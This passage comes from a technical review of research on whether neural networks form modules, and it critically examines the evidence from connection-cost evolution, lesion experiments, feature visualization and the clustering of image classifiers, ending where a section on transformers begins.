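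A test of reuse gives stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues fed the output of the addition subnetwork, along with $a$, into the multiplication subnetwork to calculate $a(a+b)$. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, the combined subnetworks matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that task without further training. Recombination also worked without the penalty, so sparsity wasn't necessary for reusable parts to exist, but the subnetworks had to be much larger.

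The study doesn't measure n-cut, so it can't show whether these subnetworks would appear as clusters in the weight graph. Subnetworks for different tasks can also share weights, whereas each neuron belongs to only one cluster. The polynomial experiment comes closest to linking the two kinds of evidence, because it too has many outputs built from a few shared ingredients. Its pruned networks trained with an L1 penalty had an n-cut of 6.67, compared with 8.47 for their shuffles. On MNIST, however, the same penalty left networks far less clusterable than their shuffles, so the effect of sparsity evidently depends on the task.

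### A cost on connections

The biological argument behind the Berkeley group's pruning is that brain connections take material to build, energy to run and time for signals to cross. Evolution should therefore favour brains with fewer and shorter connections, and modules may be a side effect. Clune and colleagues' simulations penalised networks for the sum of their squared connection lengths, and this penalty affected only 25% of selection decisions. Penalising the number of connections instead gave similar results.

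Their best evidence is that in 39% of the runs with a connection penalty, the evolved network contained a pair of neurons that each solved one half of the pattern task perfectly. This never happened without the penalty. The rise in the modularity score $Q$ is weaker evidence, because networks that incurred little penalty tended to be more modular even among randomly generated ones that couldn't do the task.

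The researchers also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, from modular to tangled, so selection for correct answers alone did not favor modules. The lowest-cost perfect networks, however, were highly modular.

The team also tried making mutations that delete a connection ten times as common as those that add one, without selecting for low connection cost. The networks neither became sparser nor formed modules. Similarly, in the random-image experiments, pruning a network that had learned nothing left it no more clusterable than shuffled versions of it. In both cases, modules or clusters appeared only when a network had to perform a task under pressure towards fewer connections.

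Pruning only partly resembles evolution under a connection cost. The cost influenced the evolved networks from the start, so selection could replace a tangled design with a modular one. The Berkeley networks had 20 epochs of ordinary training before pruning began, and by then they may already have mixed signals that could have stayed separate. Pruning also doesn't account for connection length, because the neurons have no positions. And the evolved networks were tiny, with at most 16 hidden neurons.

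An older hypothesis attributes modules to environments that keep recombining the same sub-problems, rather than to a penalty on connections. Clune and colleagues got the highest modularity by combining such environments with a connection penalty. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that recurrent networks become more modular when they learn several tasks, or learn incrementally, than when they learn only one. The Berkeley image classifiers each had a single fixed task, so they lacked this pressure towards modularity.

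Later studies support the role of connection costs but also show its limits. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that the same cost makes evolved networks hierarchical as well as modular. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, trained recurrent networks whose neurons had positions measured in mouse visual cortex. Some versions reached a $Q$ of 0.4 to 0.5, versus about 0.1 for weakly constrained networks. Others, with a different penalty on communication between neurons, performed well and developed highly structured weights but were much less modular.

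## Does removing a cluster do more damage than removing random neurons?

The most direct way to test whether a network depends on a cluster is to remove it and measure the damage. The 2020 paper did this with one network. In 2021, Hod and colleagues ran lesion experiments on five kinds of image classifier, with clusters formed in four different ways.

### What a lesion should do to an ideal module

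In the idealized modular network described earlier, removing any group lowers accuracy. Hod and colleagues therefore measure the importance of a group $c$ by the size of the drop:

$$\text{importance}(c) = \mathrm{Acc}(\theta) - \mathrm{Acc}(\theta_{-c})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\theta_{-c}$ for the same weights with every weight into or out of $c$ set to zero, and $\mathrm{Acc}$ for accuracy on test images.

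The team measured coherence, the degree to which a group's neurons respond to or serve the same feature, partly with feature visualization and partly with lesions. For the lesion version, let $\Delta_i(c)$ be the accuracy that the network loses on images of class $i$ when it loses $c$. The measure is the range

$$\max_i \Delta_i(c) - \min_i \Delta_i(c)$$

A group that detects wheels should matter a lot for trucks and hardly at all for frogs, which gives a wide range.

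General damage to the network can also produce a wide range. A badly damaged digit classifier may call every image a 3. It then loses no accuracy on 3s and nearly all of it on the other digits, so the range is close to 100 percentage points even if the removed neurons had no special connection with 3s. The range is therefore informative only when compared with the ranges for other lesions of the same size.

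### From clusters to percentiles

Hod and colleagues built two graphs of each network. One was the weight graph. In the other, the edge between two neurons was the squared Spearman correlation of their activations on a set of validation images. Spearman correlation uses the ranks of the activations rather than their values, so two neurons that always rise together score 1 even if the relationship is curved. Squaring makes a negative correlation count as much as a positive one of the same size. The team used activations from before the ReLU step, reasoning that how far a neuron falls below zero may carry information.

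They divided each graph both all at once (network-wide) and one layer at a time, using only that layer and its neighbours (layer-wise). Network-wide clustering used 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet ones. Because layers at different depths tend to represent different things, they then split each network-wide cluster into subclusters. They set the layer-wise method to produce the same number of groups in each layer.

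The team removed one subcluster at a time, skipping any that had only one neuron or filled a whole layer. For each subcluster, they also drew 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer, removed each set in turn, and ranked the 20 results.

Suppose removing a subcluster of 12 neurons lowers accuracy by three points. Removing each of the 19 random sets separately lowers it by one point on average, and only one of those sets lowers it by more than three. The subcluster then ranks second of 20 for damage. Its percentile is the middle of the second of 20 equal steps, $(2 - 0.5)/20 = 0.075$. Low percentiles count in favour of specialization.

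Comparing the removal of a subcluster with the removal of random neurons has little power when the subcluster is large. If a subcluster contains 200 of a layer's 256 neurons, a random set of 200 from that layer will include about 156 of them, so removing either set will do similar damage whatever the subcluster's role.

### Combining the percentiles

A network has many subclusters, so Hod and colleagues summarize their percentiles $p_1, \dots, p_n$ with what they call the Fisher statistic:

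$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

If the subclusters were no different from random sets, each of the 20 possible percentiles would be equally likely, and the expected value of $F$ would be

$$-\frac{1}{20}\big(\log 0.025 + \log 0.075 + \dots + \log 0.975\big) \approx 0.98$$

A higher value means that unusually many subclusters rank near the top. The value is largest, at $-\log 0.025 \approx 3.69$, when every subcluster ranks ahead of all its random sets.

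The logarithm makes the statistic lopsided. A subcluster that ranks first adds 3.69 to the sum, while one that ranks last adds only 0.03. If half the subclusters rank first and half rank last, then

$$F = \frac{3.69 + 0.03}{2} \approx 1.86$$

This is far above 0.98, even though half of the subclusters matter less than any random set. A high Fisher statistic is therefore evidence that some clusters matter, but it is little evidence about the typical cluster.

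For the typical cluster, Hod and colleagues use an effect measure. If $x$ is the damage from removing a subcluster and $\mu$ the average damage from its random sets, the effect measure is the average over subclusters of

$$\frac{2x}{x+\mu}$$

This measure is 1 when $x$ and $\mu$ are equal, 0 when removing the subcluster does nothing, and close to 2 when removing the subcluster does far more damage than removing random neurons. The team preferred it to the ratio $x/\mu$, which is undefined when $\mu$ is zero. In the example with drops of three points and one point, the measure is 1.5.

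The effect measure rises above 1 more slowly than it falls below 1, so random variation alone lowers its average, which makes values below 1 hard to interpret. Suppose that four lesions in five do nothing and the fifth lowers performance by ten points. The average drop is two points, so randomly chosen sets would score 1.67 one time in five and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.33. The right baseline is the score of random sets measured against other random sets, which the published tables don't include.

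To get a p-value for a network, the team multiplied $F$ by $2n$ and compared the result with a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, which it would follow if the percentiles were uniform. They trained five networks for each of the smaller architectures and averaged the five p-values. They then calculated how often five uniform random numbers would have an average that low. An average of 0.1 becomes about 0.0003, because five independent networks would seldom all have such low p-values by chance. One extreme network isn't enough to produce a low combined p-value, though. If one p-value is near 0 and the other four are 0.5, the average is 0.4, which becomes 0.22.

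The last correction accounts for the number of tests, which was 80 including those based on visualization. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,j/80$. The tests with the $j$ smallest p-values count as significant, and on average no more than 5% of them should be false positives. Here the cut-off was 0.025, and 40 tests passed. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure assumes independent tests. This assumption doesn't quite hold, since many of the tests reuse the same networks.

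### How much accuracy falls

The table gives the results for overall accuracy when the clusters came from the whole weight graph. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Network | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 ± 0.06 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 ± 0.05 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 ± 0.07 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 ± 0.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 ± 0.05 |

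All five Fisher statistics are significantly above 0.98. If some share of the subclusters ranked above all their random sets and the rest were spread evenly across the ranks, a statistic of 2.13 would require that share to be about 42%, and 2.54 would require about 58%. The statistic for ResNet-18 would require only 16%.

The effect measures are less favourable. Only the MLP and VGG-16 score clearly above 1. VGG-16's score of 1.21 would mean that removing a subcluster did about 50% more harm than removing a random set of neurons, if that ratio were the same for every subcluster. By the same calculation, removing a subcluster from the CIFAR-10 networks would do about half as much harm as removing a random set. The bias in the measure accounts for an unknown part of that shortfall. Dividing these networks into 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16 gave Fisher statistics of 1.85 and 1.63, and the effect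 measures were still below 1.

Hod and colleagues count a high Fisher statistic with a low effect measure as a positive result, because the method has found some groups worth examining further. That is reasonable if the purpose of clustering is to screen a network for groups to study. But the result gives weaker support to Casper and colleagues' summary that such networks are often "locally specialized".

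The screening also left out single neurons. Both methods started with the same number of groups in each layer, but judging from VGG-16's published p-values and Fisher statistics, only about 80 subclusters were tested for network-wide weight clusters, compared with about 330 for layer-wise ones. Most of the network-wide subclusters were therefore probably single neurons, so the lesion results don't apply to them.

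The MLP clusters in the lesion experiments may not have been well separated. These MLPs had the same shape as those of Filan and colleagues but were trained without pruning. Without pruning or dropout, MLPs trained on MNIST are barely more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Yet the MLP subclusters gave some of the strongest lesion results, so their importance is unlikely to come from isolation from the rest of the network.

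### Strong neurons and weak neurons

As in the 2020 lesions, the random sets match each subcluster in size and layer but not in connection strength, which might explain the difference in damage.

An algorithm that only separates strong neurons from weak ones, without finding any sub-tasks, can produce results much like those of the CIFAR-10 networks, which have a Fisher statistic of 1.50 and an average effect measure of 0.68. For example, a layer might have 20 neurons, of which ten contribute equally to performance and ten have almost no effect. Removing the strong group would do more damage than removing any random set of ten, and removing the weak group would do less, which gives a Fisher statistic of 1.86. If damage adds up neuron by neuron, removing a random set does on average half the damage of removing the strong group. The effect measure is then 1.33 for the strong group and 0 for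 the weak group, for an average of 0.67.

Spectral clustering could plausibly sort neurons in this way. A neuron with no strong connection to any group lands near the middle of the embedding, as the two inputs did in the rearranged six-neuron network, and k-means may put these neurons in the same cluster.

An effect measure above 1 is also consistent with this explanation. For example, if half of a layer's neurons are weak and share one cluster, while the strong half is split among nine clusters, the average is 1.2, about the same as for VGG-16. Using random sets matched for total connection strength would settle whether this explanation is right, and would take no more computation than using the existing sets.

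### No specialization by class

The range of damage across classes gives a clearer answer, and it is negative. All 20 effect measures in the main results, for five kinds of network and four kinds of clustering, are below 1, from 0.41 to 0.98. For network-wide weight clusters:

| Network | Fisher statistic, class range | Effect measure, class range |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 0.84 | 0.53 |
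| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.13 | 0.96 |

The bias in the effect measure applies here too, but in most networks the Fisher statistics agree with it. The most informative case is VGG-16, where removing subclusters did more damage overall than removing random sets of neurons. That would normally widen the range of damage across classes, but the damage was spread more evenly. However, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the range depends on the two most extreme of 1,000 noisy figures.

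The CIFAR-10 networks are the exception, with a highly significant Fisher statistic of 2.12, but this is weak evidence of class-specific clusters. The effect measure averaged 0.41, and it must be above 1 for any subcluster that beats all 19 of its random sets, so well over half of the subclusters did not beat all of theirs. Those subclusters must have ranked fairly well despite having small ranges, which is possible only if most random lesions had very little effect and a few had a large one. A subcluster can then outrank most of its random sets even if removing it has almost no effect.

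An appendix reports some values slightly above 1 for CIFAR-10 networks trained without regularization. These values are weak evidence because the same rows of numbers appear in both the lesion table and the visualization table. At least one of the tables must contain a copying error, and Filan's thesis reproduces both tables.

In the thesis, Filan calls the lack of class-specific structure a "negative result". He sees some tension between it and the usual view of neurons as detectors of high-level features, since a detector for wheels or beaks should matter more for some classes than for others. The result fits better with parts that do general work every class needs, such as finding edges or adjusting for brightness. But one would equally expect this result if the clusters had no distinct jobs, and a lesion score can't distinguish between these two explanations.

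Some groups of neurons do matter for particular kinds of image. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* switched off neurons in an image network that were selected by their responses, such as those that respond more to faces than to other things. The more strongly a category's images activated the face-selective neurons, the more recognition of that category suffered, with a correlation of −0.61. Silencing only the face-selective neurons in the first five layers also reduced the response to faces in the sixth, which is evidence of a functional link between layers. So spectral clustering probably failed to find class-specific clusters at least partly because of how it chooses neurons.

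### Clusters from weights and clusters from activations

Hod and colleagues expected the choice of graph to matter. The weight graph is built without images, so it can't reflect which neurons are active together, and layer-wise clustering leaves out everything beyond the neighbouring layers. The table gives the Fisher statistics for accuracy drops under all four methods.

| Network | Weights, network-wide | Weights, layer-wise | Activations, network-wide | Activations, layer-wise |
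|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.46 | 1.69 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 1.46 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 2.15 | 1.89 | 1.66 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.31 |

All 20 values are significant except the one for layer-wise weight clusters in the small CNNs. Network-wide weight clusters have the highest value in three of the five rows. The effect measures don't consistently favour activations either. In the MLPs, both kinds of activation cluster scored below 1, while both kinds of weight cluster scored above 1.

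This result is encouraging for the study of weights because it suggests that researchers can look for candidate clusters without first choosing a set of images.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its edges in the weight graph but not the ranks of its activations, so the Spearman correlations stay the same. The lesion results for activation clusters therefore can't be artefacts of how training scaled the weights.

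However, two clustering methods can get similar scores while grouping neurons differently. Hod and colleagues compared how well the two kinds of clustering did, but not whether they grouped the same neurons. *Clustering units in neural networks* found that groupings based on what drives neurons agreed little with groupings based on what the neurons affect, and clusters based on weights might differ as much from those based on activations. Two methods could also score alike because both tend to separate strong neurons from weak ones.

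### Backup, and lesions that undo each other

Removing one group of neurons at a time can miss a group that matters, because other neurons may do the same job. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates this with an orchestra, where the other string players can usually cover for one who is missing, but the performance suffers badly without the whole string section. Removing a cluster that holds every copy of some detector does more damage than removing the same number of scattered neurons, but if the copies are spread across several clusters, each cluster looks unimportant when it is removed alone.

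Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, showed that single lesions can be misleading even in a tiny network. They evolved a network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, where it scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. They then removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Removing neuron 0 made almost no difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. That connection is inhibitory, so a plausible explanation is that the neuron sends misleading signals without it, whereas a removed neuron sends none.

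They also removed neurons in many combinations and calculated each one's Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. Put the elements in a random order and add them to the network one by one. The Shapley value of element $i$ is its average contribution over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of elements that come before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score of the network with only those elements intact. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most influential of all. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a few pairs in which a second lesion restored performance that the first had disrupted.

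The method would account for clusters that back each other up. Suppose a network is 98% accurate with either or both of two clusters and 10% accurate with neither. Removing just one doesn't lower accuracy, so single lesions make both look useless. Each has a Shapley value of 44 points, the average of the 88 points it contributes when it is added first and the zero it contributes when it is added second. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders, which for 80 subclusters would take about 80,000 lesions, a practical number for a network the size of the Berkeley MLPs. The paired lesions of 2020 were a step in this direction, but the 2021 study returned to removing one group at a time.

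### Damage from unfamiliar signals

A lesion can also reduce accuracy without removing any information. For example, a neuron might output about 5 for every image. That output carries no information about the image, but later neurons were trained with it as an input. Setting it to zero shifts the total input of each of those neurons to values that never occurred in training, and accuracy may collapse.

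Removing random neurons also causes such shifts, so the comparison removes part of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. The shifts from a random set push later neurons in different directions and partly cancel. The neurons in a cluster connect strongly to the same later neurons, and if they push the same way, their shifts add up.

The usual remedy is to replace a neuron's output with a more typical value than zero. Watanabe and colleagues used the neuron's average output over the training data, which would make removing the constant neuron harmless. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* used the neuron's value on a slightly altered input with a different correct answer, and got similar results with averages and with zeros. Hod and colleagues used only zeros, so it is unknown whether the choice would matter as little for clusters in image classifiers.

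### No double dissociation

Importance and class range each describe one subcluster at a time, so they can't show that two clusters do different jobs. That requires comparing the damage from removing each one. Suppose that removing cluster $X$ lowers accuracy by 20 points on cats and 2 on ships, and that removing cluster $Y$ does the same. Both have a wide class range, and both may be important, but there is no sign that they do different things. For a double dissociation, removing $Y$ would have to lower accuracy on ships but not on cats. Saha and colleagues treat this pattern as the standard of evidence for separate functions. Hod and colleagues didn't look for it, although the per-class losses they had already computed would have been enough for a first attempt.

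Even a double dissociation can mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated an old computer chip and removed its transistors one at a time to see which of several games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Some transistors stopped only one game, so a researcher could easily have concluded that one transistor was specific to Donkey Kong and another to Space Invaders. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and are not specific to any game. Fakhar and Hilgetag add that double dissociations also rest on single lesions, so they too can miss what a part does when another part can take over its job.

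The safest test uses a network whose sub-tasks are known in advance. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an early version of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used a network made of two halves with 100 neurons each. Each half received its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not, so the halves needed to share only one bit of information. After training, the researchers froze the network, retrained only a small readout from each half, and measured how well each half could identify its own digit and the other half's.

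Networks with a modularity score of 0.35, out of a possible 0.5, showed little or no specialization, although only about 15% of their connections ran between the halves. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only when the score was above 0.49, at which point about 1% of connections ran between the halves.

The same approach would suit the task in which an MLP adds two digits placed side by side. One could remove each cluster in turn, retrain a small readout to identify the left or right digit, and see whether some clusters matter only for the left digit and others only for the right.

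## Do the neurons in a cluster respond to the same things?

Lesions can show how much a network depends on a cluster, but not whether the cluster's neurons work on the same thing. If they do, an image that strongly activates one of them should usually activate the others too. Feature visualization tries to compute an image that activates chosen neurons as strongly as possible.

### One image for a whole subcluster

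The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. It starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the chosen neurons, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that excites them more, and repeats. Hod, Casper and colleagues took 100 such steps for each subcluster in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), an early version of the paper with the lesion experiments. They randomly shifted and rescaled the image along the way so that the result wouldn't depend on exact pixel positions.

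The highest value that the search reaches is the subcluster's score, which approximates

$$\text{score}(c) = \max_x \sum_{j \in c} |z_j(x)|$$

where $z_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on image $x$ before the ReLU step. For a convolutional channel, $|z_j(x)|$ is the sum of the absolute activations over all positions in the image. Because of the absolute values, pushing a neuron far below zero counts as much as pushing it far above, although the ReLU would then silence it. Two neurons that detect opposite things can therefore count as related.

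A subcluster of four neurons can get half the maximum score even if the neurons respond to entirely unrelated things. Suppose that the neurons are in the first layer of an MLP and have no biases, that the squares of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 1, and that the squares of the image's pixel values must also add up to 1. If all four neurons have the same weights, the best image matches those weights and drives each neuron to 1, for a score of 4. If their weights point in perpendicular directions, the best image is a compromise that drives each neuron to 0.5, for a score of 2.

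The score also rises if the neurons have larger weights, so rescaling a ReLU neuron can change the score without changing the network's answers. The random sets that Hod and colleagues used for comparison match each subcluster in size and layer, but not in the scale of their weights. Dividing each neuron's activation by the highest value it can reach alone, then adding up the results, would remove this effect.

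The other measure is the entropy of the probabilities that the network gives to the classes when shown the finished image. The entropy is 0 if the network gives one class a probability of 1, and about 2.30 if it gives ten classes equal probability.

If a subcluster detects wheels, an image full of wheel-like shapes should excite all of it and give a high score. The network should also be more likely to classify the image as a car or truck, which gives a low entropy. A subcluster that detects edges for every class might get a high score without a low entropy. Neurons with nothing in common should do no better than random sets on either measure.

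### Higher scores, but no link to class

The table gives the effect measure for the score, followed by the Fisher statistic in brackets. If subclusters were no different from random sets, the effect measure would be about 1 and the Fisher statistic about 0.98.

| Network | Weights, network-wide | Weights, layer-wise | Activations, network-wide | Activations, layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.003 (1.32) | 1.024 (1.21) | 1.020 (1.34) | 1.026 (1.36) |
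| Small CNN, MNIST | 0.998 (1.10) | 1.004 (1.02) | 0.933 (1.09) | 0.925 (1.05) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.871 (1.46) | 1.013 (1.00) | 1.327 (2.34) | 1.379 (2.67) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.043 (1.72) | 1.076 (1.90) | 1.066 (1.83) | 1.056 (1.85) |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.061 (1.91) | 1.099 (2.23) | 1.046 (1.87) | 1.081 (2.01) |

Fifteen of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant. The exceptions are all four for the small CNNs and the one for layer-wise weight clusters in the CIFAR-10 networks.

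Most of the effects are small. In the ImageNet networks, the effect measures imply that weight clusters score about 9% to 22% higher than random sets, assuming the ratio is the same for every subcluster. In the MLPs, the advantage is at most about 5%. By comparison, going from unrelated neurons to identical ones in the four-neuron example raised the score by 100%. The Fisher statistics look more impressive because they depend only on rank. If random sets all score about the same, a subcluster needs only a slightly higher score to rank above all 19 random sets it is compared with.

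The only large effect is in the activation clusters of the CIFAR-10 networks, which score about twice as high as random sets of neurons. Part of this effect comes from how Hod and colleagues formed the clusters. They grouped neurons whose activations rise and fall together on real images, so an image that excites one neuron in a cluster is likely to excite the rest. Weight clusters are a more independent test because no images were used to form them, although neurons that share strong inputs should be fairly easy to excite together anyway.

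In the same CIFAR-10 networks, network-wide weight clusters scored about 23% lower than random sets. The downward bias in the effect measure, which made low values hard to interpret for lesions, probably explains little of this. If random sets' scores varied by 20%, the bias would lower the average by only about 0.01. Despite the low average, unusually many subclusters ranked near the top, as shown by the Fisher statistic of 1.46. The lesion results for these networks had the same combination of a low average and many high ranks. Clustering that separates strong neurons from weak ones would explain it here too, because neurons with small incoming weights get low scores whatever they detect. The shortfall also depends on the number of clusters, with an effect measure of 1.01 for eight clusters, 0.96 for 12 and 0.87 for 16.

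Entropy provides almost no evidence of coherence. Only four of its 20 Fisher statistics are significant, three for the MLPs and one for the CIFAR-10 networks, and the highest is 1.23. For entropy, an effect measure below 1 would indicate coherence, and in the ImageNet networks all eight values lie between 0.991 and 1.004. One of the four significant results has an effect measure above 1, the opposite of what coherence would produce.

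Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters are coherent in the input features they respond to, but not in the classes they serve. This agrees with the lesion results, which also showed no specialization by class, and with the finding in *Clustering units in neural networks* that neurons with similar inputs often differ in what they affect. But Hod and colleagues' statement that scores were "reliably" above those of random sets is too strong, because it doesn't hold for the small CNNs.

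### Left digits and right digits

The clearest example of coherent clusters comes from MLPs that take images of two digits squeezed side by side and output the last digit of their sum. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, Hod and colleagues mapped the correlation between its activation and each pixel, using real test images rather than optimized ones. They flipped the sign of any map that pointed against most of the others in its cluster, so that neurons with opposite responses wouldn't cancel out, and then averaged the maps within each cluster.

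Nearly every cluster's map was strong on one half of the image and faint on the other, with all four clustering methods. Maps for random sets of neurons were less one-sided. This comparison is by eye, because the paper gives no measure of how one-sided a map is.

The clustering picked up a real difference between neurons, because the random sets mix left-leaning and right-leaning neurons and produce maps that cover both halves. But the layout of the input alone might create that difference. The pixels of one digit vary together and are unrelated to those of the other, because the two digits are drawn independently. Before training, some neurons' random weights lean to the left by chance. These neurons have heavier edges to the same pixels and more similar activations, so either kind of clustering could group them before the network has learned anything. Maps from an untrained network would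 show how much of the pattern arises this way, but Hod and colleagues compared the clusters only with random sets from the trained networks.

One-sided clusters could also do the same job. In the version of the task where both digits belong to the same class, a network can add up evidence for that class from each side, much as the greenhouse controller added the readings from its main and spare sensors. Both versions use the same layout, so comparing their maps would show whether one-sidedness depends on the task.

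For the version with sums, there is a better reason to think that the sides are separate sub-tasks. The paper describes how an MLP could do the addition with 100 hidden neurons, one for each pair of digits. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and weights of 1 from the detectors for its left and right digits, so it is active only when both digits are present. It then activates the output for their sum. Every hidden layer of these MLPs has enough neurons for this solution. Because the solution recognizes each digit separately before combining them, it should produce one-sided clusters in the first layer. The maps cover only that layer, though, so they can't show whether the two sides stay separate until the network has recognized the digits.

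### Clusters of copies

A cluster of duplicate neurons would also look coherent, because an image that excites one copy excites them all. In the four-neuron example, identical neurons reached the highest possible score. Neurons that detect a car's windows, body and wheels would probably score lower, even though they are much closer to what people mean by a working part. A cluster of duplicates can also look important, because a lesion removes every copy at once.

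Filan gives two replies to this objection in the thesis. One is that clusters based on activations should pick up duplicates more easily than clusters based on weights. If duplicates explained the results, activation clusters should be more important and more coherent than weight clusters, but they aren't consistently either.

This reply works fairly well for importance, where weight clusters often did better than activation clusters. For coherence, it fails in the networks where duplicates are most likely. These are the CIFAR-10 networks, the only ones in the study that Filan describes as trained with dropout, which encourages copies. Their activation clusters scored far above their weight clusters. The reply also depends on weight clustering finding fewer duplicates than activation clustering does. Copies of a neuron have similar weights as well as similar activations, so both methods might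 find them about equally often. Similar results would then be no evidence against duplication.

The other reply uses CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty. Filan expects less redundancy in these networks and reports that their clusters were more important and more coherent in many cases. This is the right kind of test, but the results are unreliable because the copying error mentioned earlier put identical rows for these networks in the lesion and visualization tables.

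The standard errors suggest that the repeated rows are visualization results. In those rows, the standard errors for the first measure range from 0.003 to 0.007. For the networks trained with dropout, they range from 0.004 to 0.011 in the visualization table, but from 0.030 to 0.066 in the lesion table.

If that is right, the numbers support the objection more than the reply. The effect measures for activation clusters would fall from 1.33 and 1.38 to 1.03 and 1.05 without regularization, so the one large coherence effect would almost disappear in the networks with less redundancy. Network-wide weight clusters would rise from 0.87 to 1.03, still a small effect. If the rows are lesion results instead, they suggest that clusters can be important without much redundancy but give no information about visualization scores. The two groups of networks also differed in accuracy (90% to 91% without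 regularization, 83% to 87% with it), so redundancy may not be the only reason for any difference.

A more direct test would be to silence half of a subcluster and double the output of the other half. Accuracy should stay about the same if the neurons are copies, and fall if they do different parts of a shared job.

### Whether optimized images can be trusted

A more general problem with feature visualization is that the image that excites a neuron most strongly may be nothing like the images the network normally handles. Filan saw this in a network trained to predict rewards in a video game, where every true reward was either 0 or 10. After 128 steps of optimization starting from a real winning moment, the predicted reward had risen to 1,401 and the image looked like random pixels.

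Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a visualization can be unrelated to how a neuron responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to a trained image classifier. The circuit includes a detector that distinguishes photographs from optimized images with 99.5% accuracy. Its output neuron responds to feathers in photographs but to donuts in optimized images, so its visualization shows a donut. Doing this to every neuron in the last layer reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

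Nobody tampered with the networks in the clustering studies, so an experiment on an unmodified network, Inception-V1, is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues ran the visualization for each class through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those produced by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means the visualization resembles the photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

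They also proved that even a perfect visualization of a neuron guarantees very little about its responses to other images. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 0 and 1. Someone who knows nothing else can guess 0.5 for every image and never be wrong by more than 0.5. Knowing which images give the highest and lowest activations doesn't improve this guarantee. For any neuron and any rule that makes predictions from those two images, there is another possible neuron with the same two extreme images for which the rule is wrong by at least 0.5 on some image. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for weighted sums of two or more inputs. Real neurons may be more predictable than this worst case, but two neurons with the same highest-activating image need not respond alike to photographs.

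A high score for a subcluster therefore shows that some image can excite all its neurons together, which is weaker evidence than finding that ordinary images do. The images in the clustering study may be especially unnatural, because Hod and colleagues optimized raw pixels without the penalties that researchers use to make visualizations look more realistic. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

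The entropy results are also harder to interpret. A network's output for an image unlike any it was trained on may have little to do with what a cluster does for ordinary photographs, so the lack of a link to class is weak evidence on its own. The lesion experiments are better evidence on that point because they used real test images.

Hod and colleagues could have tested the weight clusters without optimized images, because they had already computed the correlations between neurons' activations on real images to build the activation graphs. Comparing the average correlation inside each weight cluster with the average inside random sets of neurons would test directly whether the neurons respond together, and rescaling a neuron wouldn't change the result. The maps from the side-by-side digits come closest to this test, since they also use real images.

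## Do the findings carry over to language models?

The Berkeley results come from image classifiers, in which each layer mostly feeds the next. Most language models are transformers, where every layer can directly affect every later one, so it isn't obvious what their weight graph should be. Researchers have drawn several graphs of these models, and the results depend heavily on which one is used.

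### Nodes and edges in a transformer

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the stream instead of replacing it, so the stream that enters layer $\ell$ is

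$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_c \Delta_c$$

where $x_0$ represents the token and its position, $\Delta_c$ is what component $c$ adds, and the sum covers every head and neuron in earlier layers.

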